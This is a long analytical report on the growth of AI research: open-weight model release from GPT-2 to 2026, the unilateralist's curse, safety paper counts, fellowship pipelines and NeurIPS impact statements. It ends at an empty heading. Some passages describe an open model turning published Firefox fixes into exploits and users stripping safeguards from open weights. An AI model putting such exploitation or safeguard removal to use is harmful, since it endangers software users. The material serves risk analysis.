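Masakhane, a network of African researchers, translators and volunteers that began in 2019, added research topics but did not lead the rest of the field to work on them. Africans speak about 2,000 languages, most of which had little or no published research on machine translation. Companies have little commercial reason to work on languages with few wealthy speakers, and outside academics may be unable to judge whether a translation is good.

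The Masakhane network divided its work on machine translation among people with different skills. Some found or wrote texts, and others translated them, trained models or judged the results. Some contributors had no formal training in the subject. Masakhane supplied a ready-made program for Google's Colab service, so participants didn't need their own GPU. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, with human evaluation for about a third of them. Members later released a dataset for recognising names of people, places and organisations in ten African languages.

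Masakhane is the clearest case of more varied researchers widening the range of research, because its members knew languages that most established researchers did not. It also weakens the assumption that shared tools always make research more alike, since its members used the same kind of software and free computing as everyone else but applied them to problems that others had ignored.

The usual measures of diversity would barely register the change. In a study that sorts papers by task, a Yoruba translation system would fall under machine translation, along with a French one. Even if Yoruba counted as a separate topic, a few dozen papers among the 19,800 at the five conferences in 2025 would hardly alter the entropy. Particular communities could therefore see real gains while measured diversity stayed flat.

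### Why new ideas from under-represented scholars spread less

Newcomers' effect on a field also depends on whether others take up their ideas. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, followed about 1.2 million people who earned US doctorates between 1977 and 2015. They counted a thesis as novel when it linked two scientific concepts for the first time, then measured how often later theses used the same link.

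Members of under-represented gender and racial groups introduced new links at higher rates than members of majority groups, but other scholars took up those links less often. Even when their contributions had the same influence, scholars from under-represented groups were less likely to have successful research careers.

Part of the difference in uptake comes from the kind of novelty. Women and other under-represented scholars tended to connect more distant concepts, and other researchers adopt such combinations less readily whoever proposes them. That might reflect unfamiliarity more than prejudice, though it would still put people with unusual backgrounds at a disadvantage. A new link between concepts may also be a bad idea, so lower uptake alone does not prove that colleagues judged the work unfairly.

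The study covers all disciplines in one country and ends before most of AI's recent growth. If the same pattern holds in AI, recruiting more varied people would widen the range of ideas that researchers propose much more than the range that others take up. Researchers could test this by tracing new combinations of concepts in AI papers and measuring whether others reuse those from well-represented groups, countries and disciplines more often than the rest. They would need to compare combinations that were equally unusual and equally well tested, since an idea from a group without much computing power may spread slowly only because nobody has tried it on a large model.

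## Releasing models when many groups can copy them, 2019 to 2026

Researchers can try an idea on a large model only if someone has made one available. XLab (2024), a University of Chicago group that studies existential risks, describes open research as the long-standing default in computer science. Free code and models had helped many newcomers enter AI. In 2019 OpenAI broke with this custom by withholding a language model that it thought people might misuse. Within months, students at two universities had tried to build their own copies.

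### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights and could write a page or more of coherent prose, although it sometimes made mistakes about the physical world, such as describing fires under water.

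OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but wanted to limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

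In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing larger versions over time and looking for harm after each one:

| Month in 2019 | Weights in the released version | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | First report on misuse and social effects |
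| November | 1.5 billion | A program to detect text written by GPT-2 |

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found the generated text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same.

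OpenAI also monitored online forums, where it found people discussing misuse but nobody writing code for it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) concede in their final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that such monitoring could miss skilled groups such as government agencies. The lack of visible misuse is also hard to interpret, because the delay may have helped people prepare, or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing.

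### The dispute over withholding it

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics, and had listed risks without analysing them. EFF feared that companies, which already had commercial reasons for secrecy, would now feel free to publish less.

EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security. Under that practice, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program keeps it secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, then publishes. No manufacturer can fix the public's tendency to believe fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

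Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that society has to restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. Photoshop, for example, did little damage because everyone learned that photographs can be fake. Zhang also credited the field's rapid progress partly to open code, and worried that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy. He wrote that OpenAI should commit to a release date if it wanted a delay.

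A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, pointed out that fake media had never been easier to produce and people had never relied more heavily on social media for the truth. It identified a weakness in the Photoshop comparison: a forger edits one picture at a time, whereas a language model can write thousands of different messages at little cost.

### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

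Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the same size as OpenAI's for about a week, on Google hardware that he believed was more powerful than the hardware OpenAI had used. He announced that he would publish the model and invited people to change his mind. After discussions with OpenAI and others, he decided not to publish it.

Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was much weaker than the original. In *Addendum*, he compares their perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. On the LAMBADA test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy scored 109.47. He blamed differences in how he had set up the training. A capable newcomer could therefore fail to reproduce the result even with enough hardware and a published paper. Leahy still thought that publishing the copy would give others a head start and undermine his case for caution.

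Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of GPT-2 in August 2019. They had never worked on language modelling, but they adapted the code of a similar model and matched GPT-2's perplexity fairly closely on most datasets. *OpenGPT-2* estimates that the training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. It argues that withholding GPT-2 could not work if so many people could rebuild it, and that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

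The Brown group says it tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about technical details but did not succeed. OpenAI reported that it had struggled to find out how far other groups' copies had progressed. Solaiman and colleagues recommended better communication between laboratories, because the effect of one group's decision to publish often depends on what the others do.

To train their model, the students had rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished collection of web text, and people were still downloading their version nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Willison notes in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

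### Volunteers build larger models

Outsiders could use OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, only through the company's servers. In July 2020 a group of volunteers formed EleutherAI to build a public equivalent. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account by members, most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. They worked on Discord, a chat platform, where anyone could read nearly all the discussions and offer help. Some people with little background in computer science were leading projects within weeks.

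This openness caused problems. Volunteers lost interest or delivered work late, and outsiders could publish the group's ideas first. Phang and colleagues also admit that the group could consider the risks of releasing a model but could not screen every public conversation for dangerous information.

EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion weights. When it appeared in 2022, it was the largest English language model that anyone could download, but only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2, helped develop GPT-NeoX-20B. The group had plenty of willing contributors but depended on companies such as CoreWeave and Google for computing power.

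BigScience, a project that began in 2021, solved that problem with public money. The French state granted it time on Jean Zay, a national supercomputer with nearly 2,700 GPUs. More than 1,200 people registered, including linguists, philosophers and lawyers as well as computer scientists, according to *BLOOM* (2022). *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers traced contributions from 308 people in 38 countries. The project produced BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights, roughly the size of GPT-3, which had appeared about two years earlier.

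BigScience tried to keep its model, BLOOM, open while limiting harm. Its members wrote an ethical charter and a licence that restricts how people may use the model. They also tried to recruit people outside the organisers' networks while the project's goals were still open to change. But because of when the supercomputer became available, they had to work on the rules for data, collect the data and analyse it all at once, although ideally each step would have built on the one before.

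### The LLaMA leak and the spread of open weights

As a compromise, some developers shared models only with people they had approved. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models, the largest of which had 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Within weeks, university groups had used LLaMA to build chatbots such as Vicuna. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and allowed most commercial uses.

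In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion had also leaked, 12 days after the company Stability AI first let people use the model on its servers, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Leaks like these require only copying a file, not training a model. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that sharing a model with more partners would make a premature release more likely. If each of 1,000 approved researchers had a 0.1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

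Several companies now release models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI lists, 45 were available only or mainly through the developer's servers, and unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release.

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone used it for economically valuable work. They think two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 140 times as many as EleutherAI's largest model.

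### How far open models lag behind

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had reported an average lag of around three months.

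Open models lag further behind the frontier in cyberattack and defence skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts this lag at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM 5.3 as the best open model. In August, a British government institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public benchmarks may understate the lag and private ones are probably the better guide.

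### The case for openness

Outsiders can study an open-weight model in ways its developer may not have thought of or may not want. A company can control who tests a model on its servers and can cut off a critic's access. *Better language models and their implications* listed the dangers of GPT-2 in general terms, and EFF argued that outside researchers could not check the list or look for remedies without the model.

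Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. Researchers need to examine and change a model's internal calculations to learn how it represents a concept, or whether training has hidden a behaviour instead of removing it. EleutherAI, which worked on AI safety from the start, needed access to weights to study how models work internally. Its members wanted a public copy of GPT-3 partly so that such models' dangers "would not be hidden behind closed doors".

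Open weights also limit how much power a few companies have. In Stanford HAI's survey, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. If all such models were closed, universities, small firms and most governments could use them only on the owners' terms. Communities can also adapt an open model to needs that its developer neglects. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the example of languages with too little text to train a model from scratch.

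However, *Open for Business* (2023) warns that companies use "open" loosely, often as marketing. The word can mean that people may inspect a system, reuse it or build on it. Someone who downloads only the weights can reuse the model and build on it, but cannot check what data went into it. Releasing weights also reduces the concentration of power only to a limited extent, since users still depend on a rich developer to make the next model.

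To keep some outside scrutiny without full release, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors would have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results, but most researchers would still have to wait for permission.

### Studies of the added risk

The risk added by releasing an open model is the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with other tools. Cornell's study of GPT-2 comes close to measuring this. Text from the full model scored only 0.19 points higher on a 10-point credibility scale than text from the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public. The study measured how convincing people found the text, but not how cheaply someone could produce it in bulk.

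Recent models can do more serious damage. In an experiment that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. They were possible because Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix some time before users receive the update. During that time, an attacker can read the fix, work out which flaw it repairs and attack browsers that still have the flaw.

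The experiment shows that an open model can carry out this attack cheaply. To calculate the added risk, researchers would also need to know how much faster or cheaper the model is than a skilled human or a closed model. A closed model's owner can refuse such requests and ban the user, although attackers may find ways around both. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it without being monitored.

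A delay of a few months can still be useful. If the best closed models acquire a dangerous skill six months before open ones, software companies can use that time to find and repair flaws. They can also deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, which would reduce the risk from both open and closed models.

### The unilateralist's curse

When many groups can release something dangerous, the most optimistic of them may decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give a simple model of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each of n groups wants to do what is best for the world and estimates the value of an action, such as publishing a discovery. Each estimate equals the true value, V, plus a random error, and a group goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

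Suppose that the action is harmful, so V is negative. A group misjudges it as beneficial if its error is greater than −V. If p is the probability of this, all n groups hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, then p is about 16%. Four groups are enough to bring P to about 50%. If each group has only a 2% chance of misjudging a harmful release as safe, P rises more slowly but still approaches certainty:

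| Independent groups | Chance that at least one releases |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

As more groups become able to release a model, a harmful release becomes more likely, even if none of them is selfish or careless and their judgement does not get worse. A beneficial release also becomes more likely, because a few overcautious groups cannot prevent it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. Groups can share their information before deciding. If they can't, each can demand stronger evidence before acting, on the assumption that it may be the most optimistic. In one version of the model, a group that would act on any estimate above zero if it were the only group should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 if there are two groups and 1 if there are four. Groups can also follow a common rule, such as a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to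 pause certain genetic experiments until they had discussed the dangers, and the pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following year.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a strong objection to their own proposal. Many advances came from people who defied the majority, and the proposed rule might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer this objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform once limited the curse. Science now rewards originality and being first, so that pressure is probably weaker.

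### Where the arithmetic fails

AI groups are not independent, because they read the same papers, hire each other's students and discuss each other's decisions. If 200 groups formed 20 clusters whose members always agreed, n would be 20 and the chance of a release would fall from 98% to 33%. But agreement does not guarantee good judgement, since groups that share a mistaken belief will all make the same error.

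Discussion changed Leahy's mind, but it did not persuade Gokaslan and Cohen at Brown. They knew OpenAI's reasons and released their model because they disagreed with those reasons, not through random error. OpenAI's refusal to release its model may have encouraged them, since part of their aim was to show that others could build it. The 2% in the example is unlikely to stay fixed, because withholding a model can give other groups a reason to copy it.

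The cost of training matters more, because a group that cannot build a model cannot release it, however optimistic it is. If ten developers could afford to train a particular model and each independently had a 2% chance of misjudging it and releasing it, the chance of at least one release would be about 18%. As training costs fall, a model that only a few groups can build today may be within reach of many in a few years.

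Rules can also restrain developers. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often catch individual mistakes. A chemist can safely pass along a promising drug with possible side effects because later trials will test it. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories. His warning applies to open weights because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

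National laws may only shift the release of models to other countries. Bostrom and colleagues note that when countries set their own rules, the country with the most favorable view of an activity is the most likely to allow it. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies, so an American ban on releasing weights would leave those models available.

### Which numbers matter

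The growth of the research community has had little effect on who can release a new leading model. That depends on who can pay for the training, and EleutherAI's experience suggests that a large supply of capable volunteers cannot replace the money. A handful of developers could also negotiate limits with one another far more easily than thousands of research groups.

Growth in the number of researchers matters much more once a model is public, because it increases both the risks and the benefits of the release. More people can remove the model's safeguards or find harmful uses for it, but more can also discover its faults or use it for safety research. The balance depends partly on the task, because one successful attacker can do great damage, whereas defenders may need to repair every copy of a vulnerable program.

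Secrets are also harder to keep in a large research community. Giving thousands of people access to a restricted model makes a leak more likely, and a dangerous idea is more likely to be published if thousands of people could think of it. The example of 200 independent groups applies better to a cheap method that researchers can describe in a paper than to a model the size of Kimi K3. An agreement among the largest developers could delay the release of such a model, but it would not bind the more than 300,000 people who post computer science preprints each year.

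## Whether attention to safety kept pace, 2020 to 2026

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for example because someone misuses them or they pursue goals nobody intended. Growth in the wider field could have helped or hurt this research.

One claim, called dilution, is that newcomers pick up a culture of speed from the conferences and employers that reward it, and that researchers who worry about harm become a smaller share of the field. If so, safety's share of papers and jobs should fall as the field grows, and recent arrivals should know or care less about safety than their predecessors. The opposing claim, called diffusion, is that growth brings more critics and specialists, and that researchers outside the specialist groups come to treat safety as ordinary work. In that case, safety's share should rise, much of the new safety research should come from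 people with no tie to a safety organisation, and authors should change their methods when reviewers point out a possible harm. Both claims could be true in different respects, since papers about safety may multiply while the average researcher takes no more care than before.

### Safety papers and the people who write them

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. When a language model sorted all of them by title and abstract, it placed 2,328 in AI safety:

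| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

"Safety" here covers research on the risks of advanced AI, including misbehaviour by the systems themselves. It includes interpretability (the study of how a network arrives at its answers), training models to act as people intend, and attacking them to find weaknesses. Papers on fairness or ordinary factual errors belong to other categories, although the boundaries are blurry.

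Safety's share of papers rose every year from 2021, whereas it would have fallen if the field's growth had diluted attention to safety. But the gap between the number of safety papers and the number of other papers still widened. Between 2023 and 2025, the yearly total of safety papers grew by 643, while the total of all other papers grew by 4,987. Safety accounted for 11% of the added papers, well above its average share.

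The estimated share of AI research devoted to safety depends heavily on how safety is defined. Georgetown University researchers found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). In the conference data above, the share for 2019 to 2022 is 0.7%. The two counts use different papers and definitions, so they don't form a single trend.

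Part of the rise probably comes from the boom in language models. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the share of papers at leading conferences about these models grew roughly fivefold between 2022 and 2025, while safety's share in the table grew about sixfold. Much safety research now studies language models, and a researcher who once trained game-playing programs to follow instructions might today describe similar work as "alignment". Some of the growth may therefore reflect a change in subject or vocabulary rather than greater concern about harm.

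Estimates of the number of safety researchers are rougher. Organisations that focus on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 620 did technical research at 68 organisations, and around 490 worked on policy, governance or advocacy at 45 others. These figures rest on guesses based on organisations' websites. They leave out academics who study safety in ordinary university departments, and they greatly undercount at least one university group.

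The number of technical staff at specialist safety organisations grew by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. The number of people posting computer science papers on arXiv grew by about 19% a year from 2021 to 2025, going by Li and colleagues' figures. The specialist organisations have roughly kept pace with computer science, though this compares staff with authors, and over different periods.

If the specialists only kept pace, other people must have written most of the additional safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or a funder of safety research. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text had such a link. The number of linked papers rose thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56% to 16%. The list of organisations is incomplete, so the true share is higher, but the list would have to be very incomplete to reverse the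 trend. This is good evidence that safety work spread beyond the specialists, at least in what people publish.

Papers give little information about how companies divide their staff. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. She compares investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money that companies spend on making their systems more powerful. Her column is an opinion piece based on a rough estimate, and it leaves out engineers who do some safety work as part of another job. Still, safety staff could well be a shrinking share of company staff even as safety's share of conference papers rises, because a small team can publish many safety papers.

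### How people enter safety research

A newcomer can begin with a short course from an organisation such as BlueDot Impact, but the usual way into a research job is a fellowship. The largest is MATS, which pairs fellows with experienced researchers, mostly in Berkeley and London. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks, along with housing, meals and $12,000 of computing. This support removes much of the financial barrier for those it accepts.

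Few get in. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Applicants could choose more than one track:

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
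| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. It then scored the rest on research skill, technical ability and soft skills, and mentors ranked those who passed. An analysis by MATS (2026) suggests that such selection is far from precise. In three earlier cohorts, the information in fellows' applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Doing well on a coding test helped applicants get in but had no relation to those ratings. These relationships may really be somewhat stronger, because mentors could rate only the people MATS had accepted, who differ less from each other than applicants do. Still, MATS has probably turned away many people who would have done as well as those it accepted.

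Fellows tend to be early in their research careers. MATS reported that of the 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 programme, 48% were still studying for a degree and only 10% had a doctorate.

By MATS's own count, about 80% of the 446 people who had taken part by early 2026 work in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded a start-up in the area. A 2025 survey of former fellows gives higher figures, but its 123 respondents chose to answer, and successful fellows are probably over-represented. When MATS asked what had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Nobody knows how many would have found similar jobs without the programme.

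Moving into AI safety is hard even for experienced professionals. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years in technology, law, policy and other professions, who called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

MATS is one of many such fellowships. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a technical research fellowship in AI safety in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Safety organisations employed the equivalent of only about 1,100 people in 2025 and would have to roughly triple in size within a year to hire all the graduates. Some fellows will return to university, join an AI company or take a second fellowship, so the actual mismatch is smaller, but it is still large enough that it is unclear who will supervise the newcomers.

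### The dispute over growing the field

People in the safety community have worried for several years that recruitment could grow faster than good mentoring. MATS responded to critics of "mass movement building" in 2023, after it had begun to advertise on Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. It expected the average quality of applicants to fall somewhat but had not yet seen a large influx of applicants. In its defense, it cited its selection of applicants, its curriculum and a new team that gave fellows individual help with research strategy.

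John Teichman, working for the same organisation, found evidence for the worry. In late 2025 he interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They described a shortage of senior people, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations with money to spend therefore hire only people who need little guidance. They rely on recommendations from researchers they already trust, which favours applicants with the right contacts, much as DARPA's funding did in the 1960s.

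According to Teichman, AI tools have made the shortage worse. Experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and build on it. The organisations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Someone who enters the field to run experiments under supervision may find the job automated before they are ready for the next one.

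MATS's own numbers do not show mentoring falling behind. The program had about three fellows per mentor in winter 2023–24 (63 to 20) and close to one in 2026 (about 120 to 100). These ratios don't measure how many hours each mentor gives or how many jobs are open to fellows after the twelve weeks of mentoring. The shortage Teichman describes seems to arise later, when fellows look for permanent posts.

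Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, argues for breadth in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He thinks it unwise to bet on one theory because experts disagree so strongly about the risks. He compares MATS to an index fund, but also wants it to back a few long shots. On this view, more researchers are valuable because they can cover more possibilities.

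Kidd also says that most of the field's money and people support one broad strategy, building AI systems that can speed up alignment research. Opponents of this strategy reply that a system capable enough to help would already be dangerous. Kidd still sees a place for projects that would take humans decades, because AI systems might later finish what people have started.

Adding researchers does not automatically make research more varied. Teichman distinguishes "iterators", who run experiments on an established line of research, from "connectors", who invent new lines of research. Organisations now mostly want to hire iterators, but he suggests the field as a whole may gain more from people who set new agendas. A programme that trains people for today's vacancies could therefore steer them towards problems that others have already made tractable.

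The conference papers are consistent with that concern. Interpretability and alignment training make up 48% of the 2,328 safety papers. Only 34 deal mainly with scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine with "control", or limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model could do. Newcomers may prefer subjects with public models, shared software and results that reviewers recognise. But specialists post much of their research online without submitting it to a conference, and deceptive AI was less practical to study before models became capable of deception. The imbalance may therefore reflect where and when people publish as much as a preference for easy problems.

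Kidd and Teichman disagree less than the wider dispute might suggest. Both want more people who can open up new lines of research, and such people can be scarce even when there are too many junior applicants. In practice, they disagree about whether to fund more places for beginners next, or ways to bring in and keep people who could supervise them.

### What AI researchers think

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences. A strong majority thought that safety research should be a priority and that institutions should check research for possible harm before publication. These are opinions, and the respondents may act differently in their own research.

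Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who questioned thousands of researchers. Roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10%. Field wanted to know why experts differ so much, and emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of NeurIPS papers. About 10% replied, giving 111 responses. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these four:

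| Statement (shortened) | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

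The last three columns give average ratings. The wording of the questions matters a great deal, so a headline based on only one of the first two would mislead. If everyone answered both, at least a fifth of respondents thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe and also that people exaggerate the danger.

People in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. However, the occupational groups are so small that one or two different answers could change the order. The percentages Field reports for each occupation fit a total of 86 people, which would mean 14 in industry and 8 in safety research.

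Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of safety research. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

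Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. If so, growth could weaken concern about safety by bringing in people who haven't heard the arguments. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and the sample included safety researchers recruited through a fellowship, who know the terms and take the risks seriously. The association is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

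In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise it more than the news story did. This is evidence against the idea that most sceptics would change their minds once they heard the argument, though a few minutes of reading may have less effect than a course would.

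None of this settles whether newcomers care less about safety than established researchers do. Field recorded respondents' years of experience but compared their views by employer. A better test would be to ask the same questions of people who entered the field in different years, and repeat the survey over time to separate the effect of being new from a change in everyone's views.

### The NeurIPS broader-impact statements

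Conferences can make authors consider harm when they otherwise would not. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include in every paper a section on "the broader impact of their work, including possible societal consequences", both good and bad. The section did not count towards the page limit. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate group of ethics experts to examine.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) note in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that there was little official guidance on broader impact statements. Authors were unsure how reviewers would judge the statements and wanted examples. Those with very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply.

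*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", while the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, including 25% of those in theory and 24% in optimisation, but only 2% in applications, where authors could more easily picture who might use the work or be harmed by it.

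Authors wrote most often about subjects the field already recognised. In a sample of 300 statements, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness or reliability, 19% privacy and 6% effects on jobs. Authors also tended to emphasise the positive. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. This is a crude measure, since a sentence about curing disease may contain neither, but Nanayakkara and colleagues also found statements that did not mention harm or denied that there was any.

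Statements averaged 182 words when every author worked in the United States and 135 words in papers from China, though length is poor evidence of concern. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that American companies' ethics codes or different attitudes may explain the difference, but so may the effort of writing in a second language.

In a separate survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one, though 16% had asked someone else for help. Some supporters of the rule said its main value was getting authors to think the question through. An hour's thought at the end of a project can make an author aware of a risk, but it comes too late to affect the choice of problem.

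NeurIPS dropped the separate section after one year. In 2021 its organisers moved the subject into the paper checklist, saying that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements. The move made it easier to leave out that discussion, since authors could use the extra page for more results.

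The policy remains in force. The 2025 instructions, reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), state that NeurIPS will reject without review any paper that lacks a checklist. Authors must answer "Yes", "No" or "NA" to each question and justify the answer in a sentence or two. One question in the current version is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" and explains that it mentions a benefit but no harms. The answer is honest and may be reasonable for a statistical method, but it shows how little the question requires.

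### What authors do about possible harm

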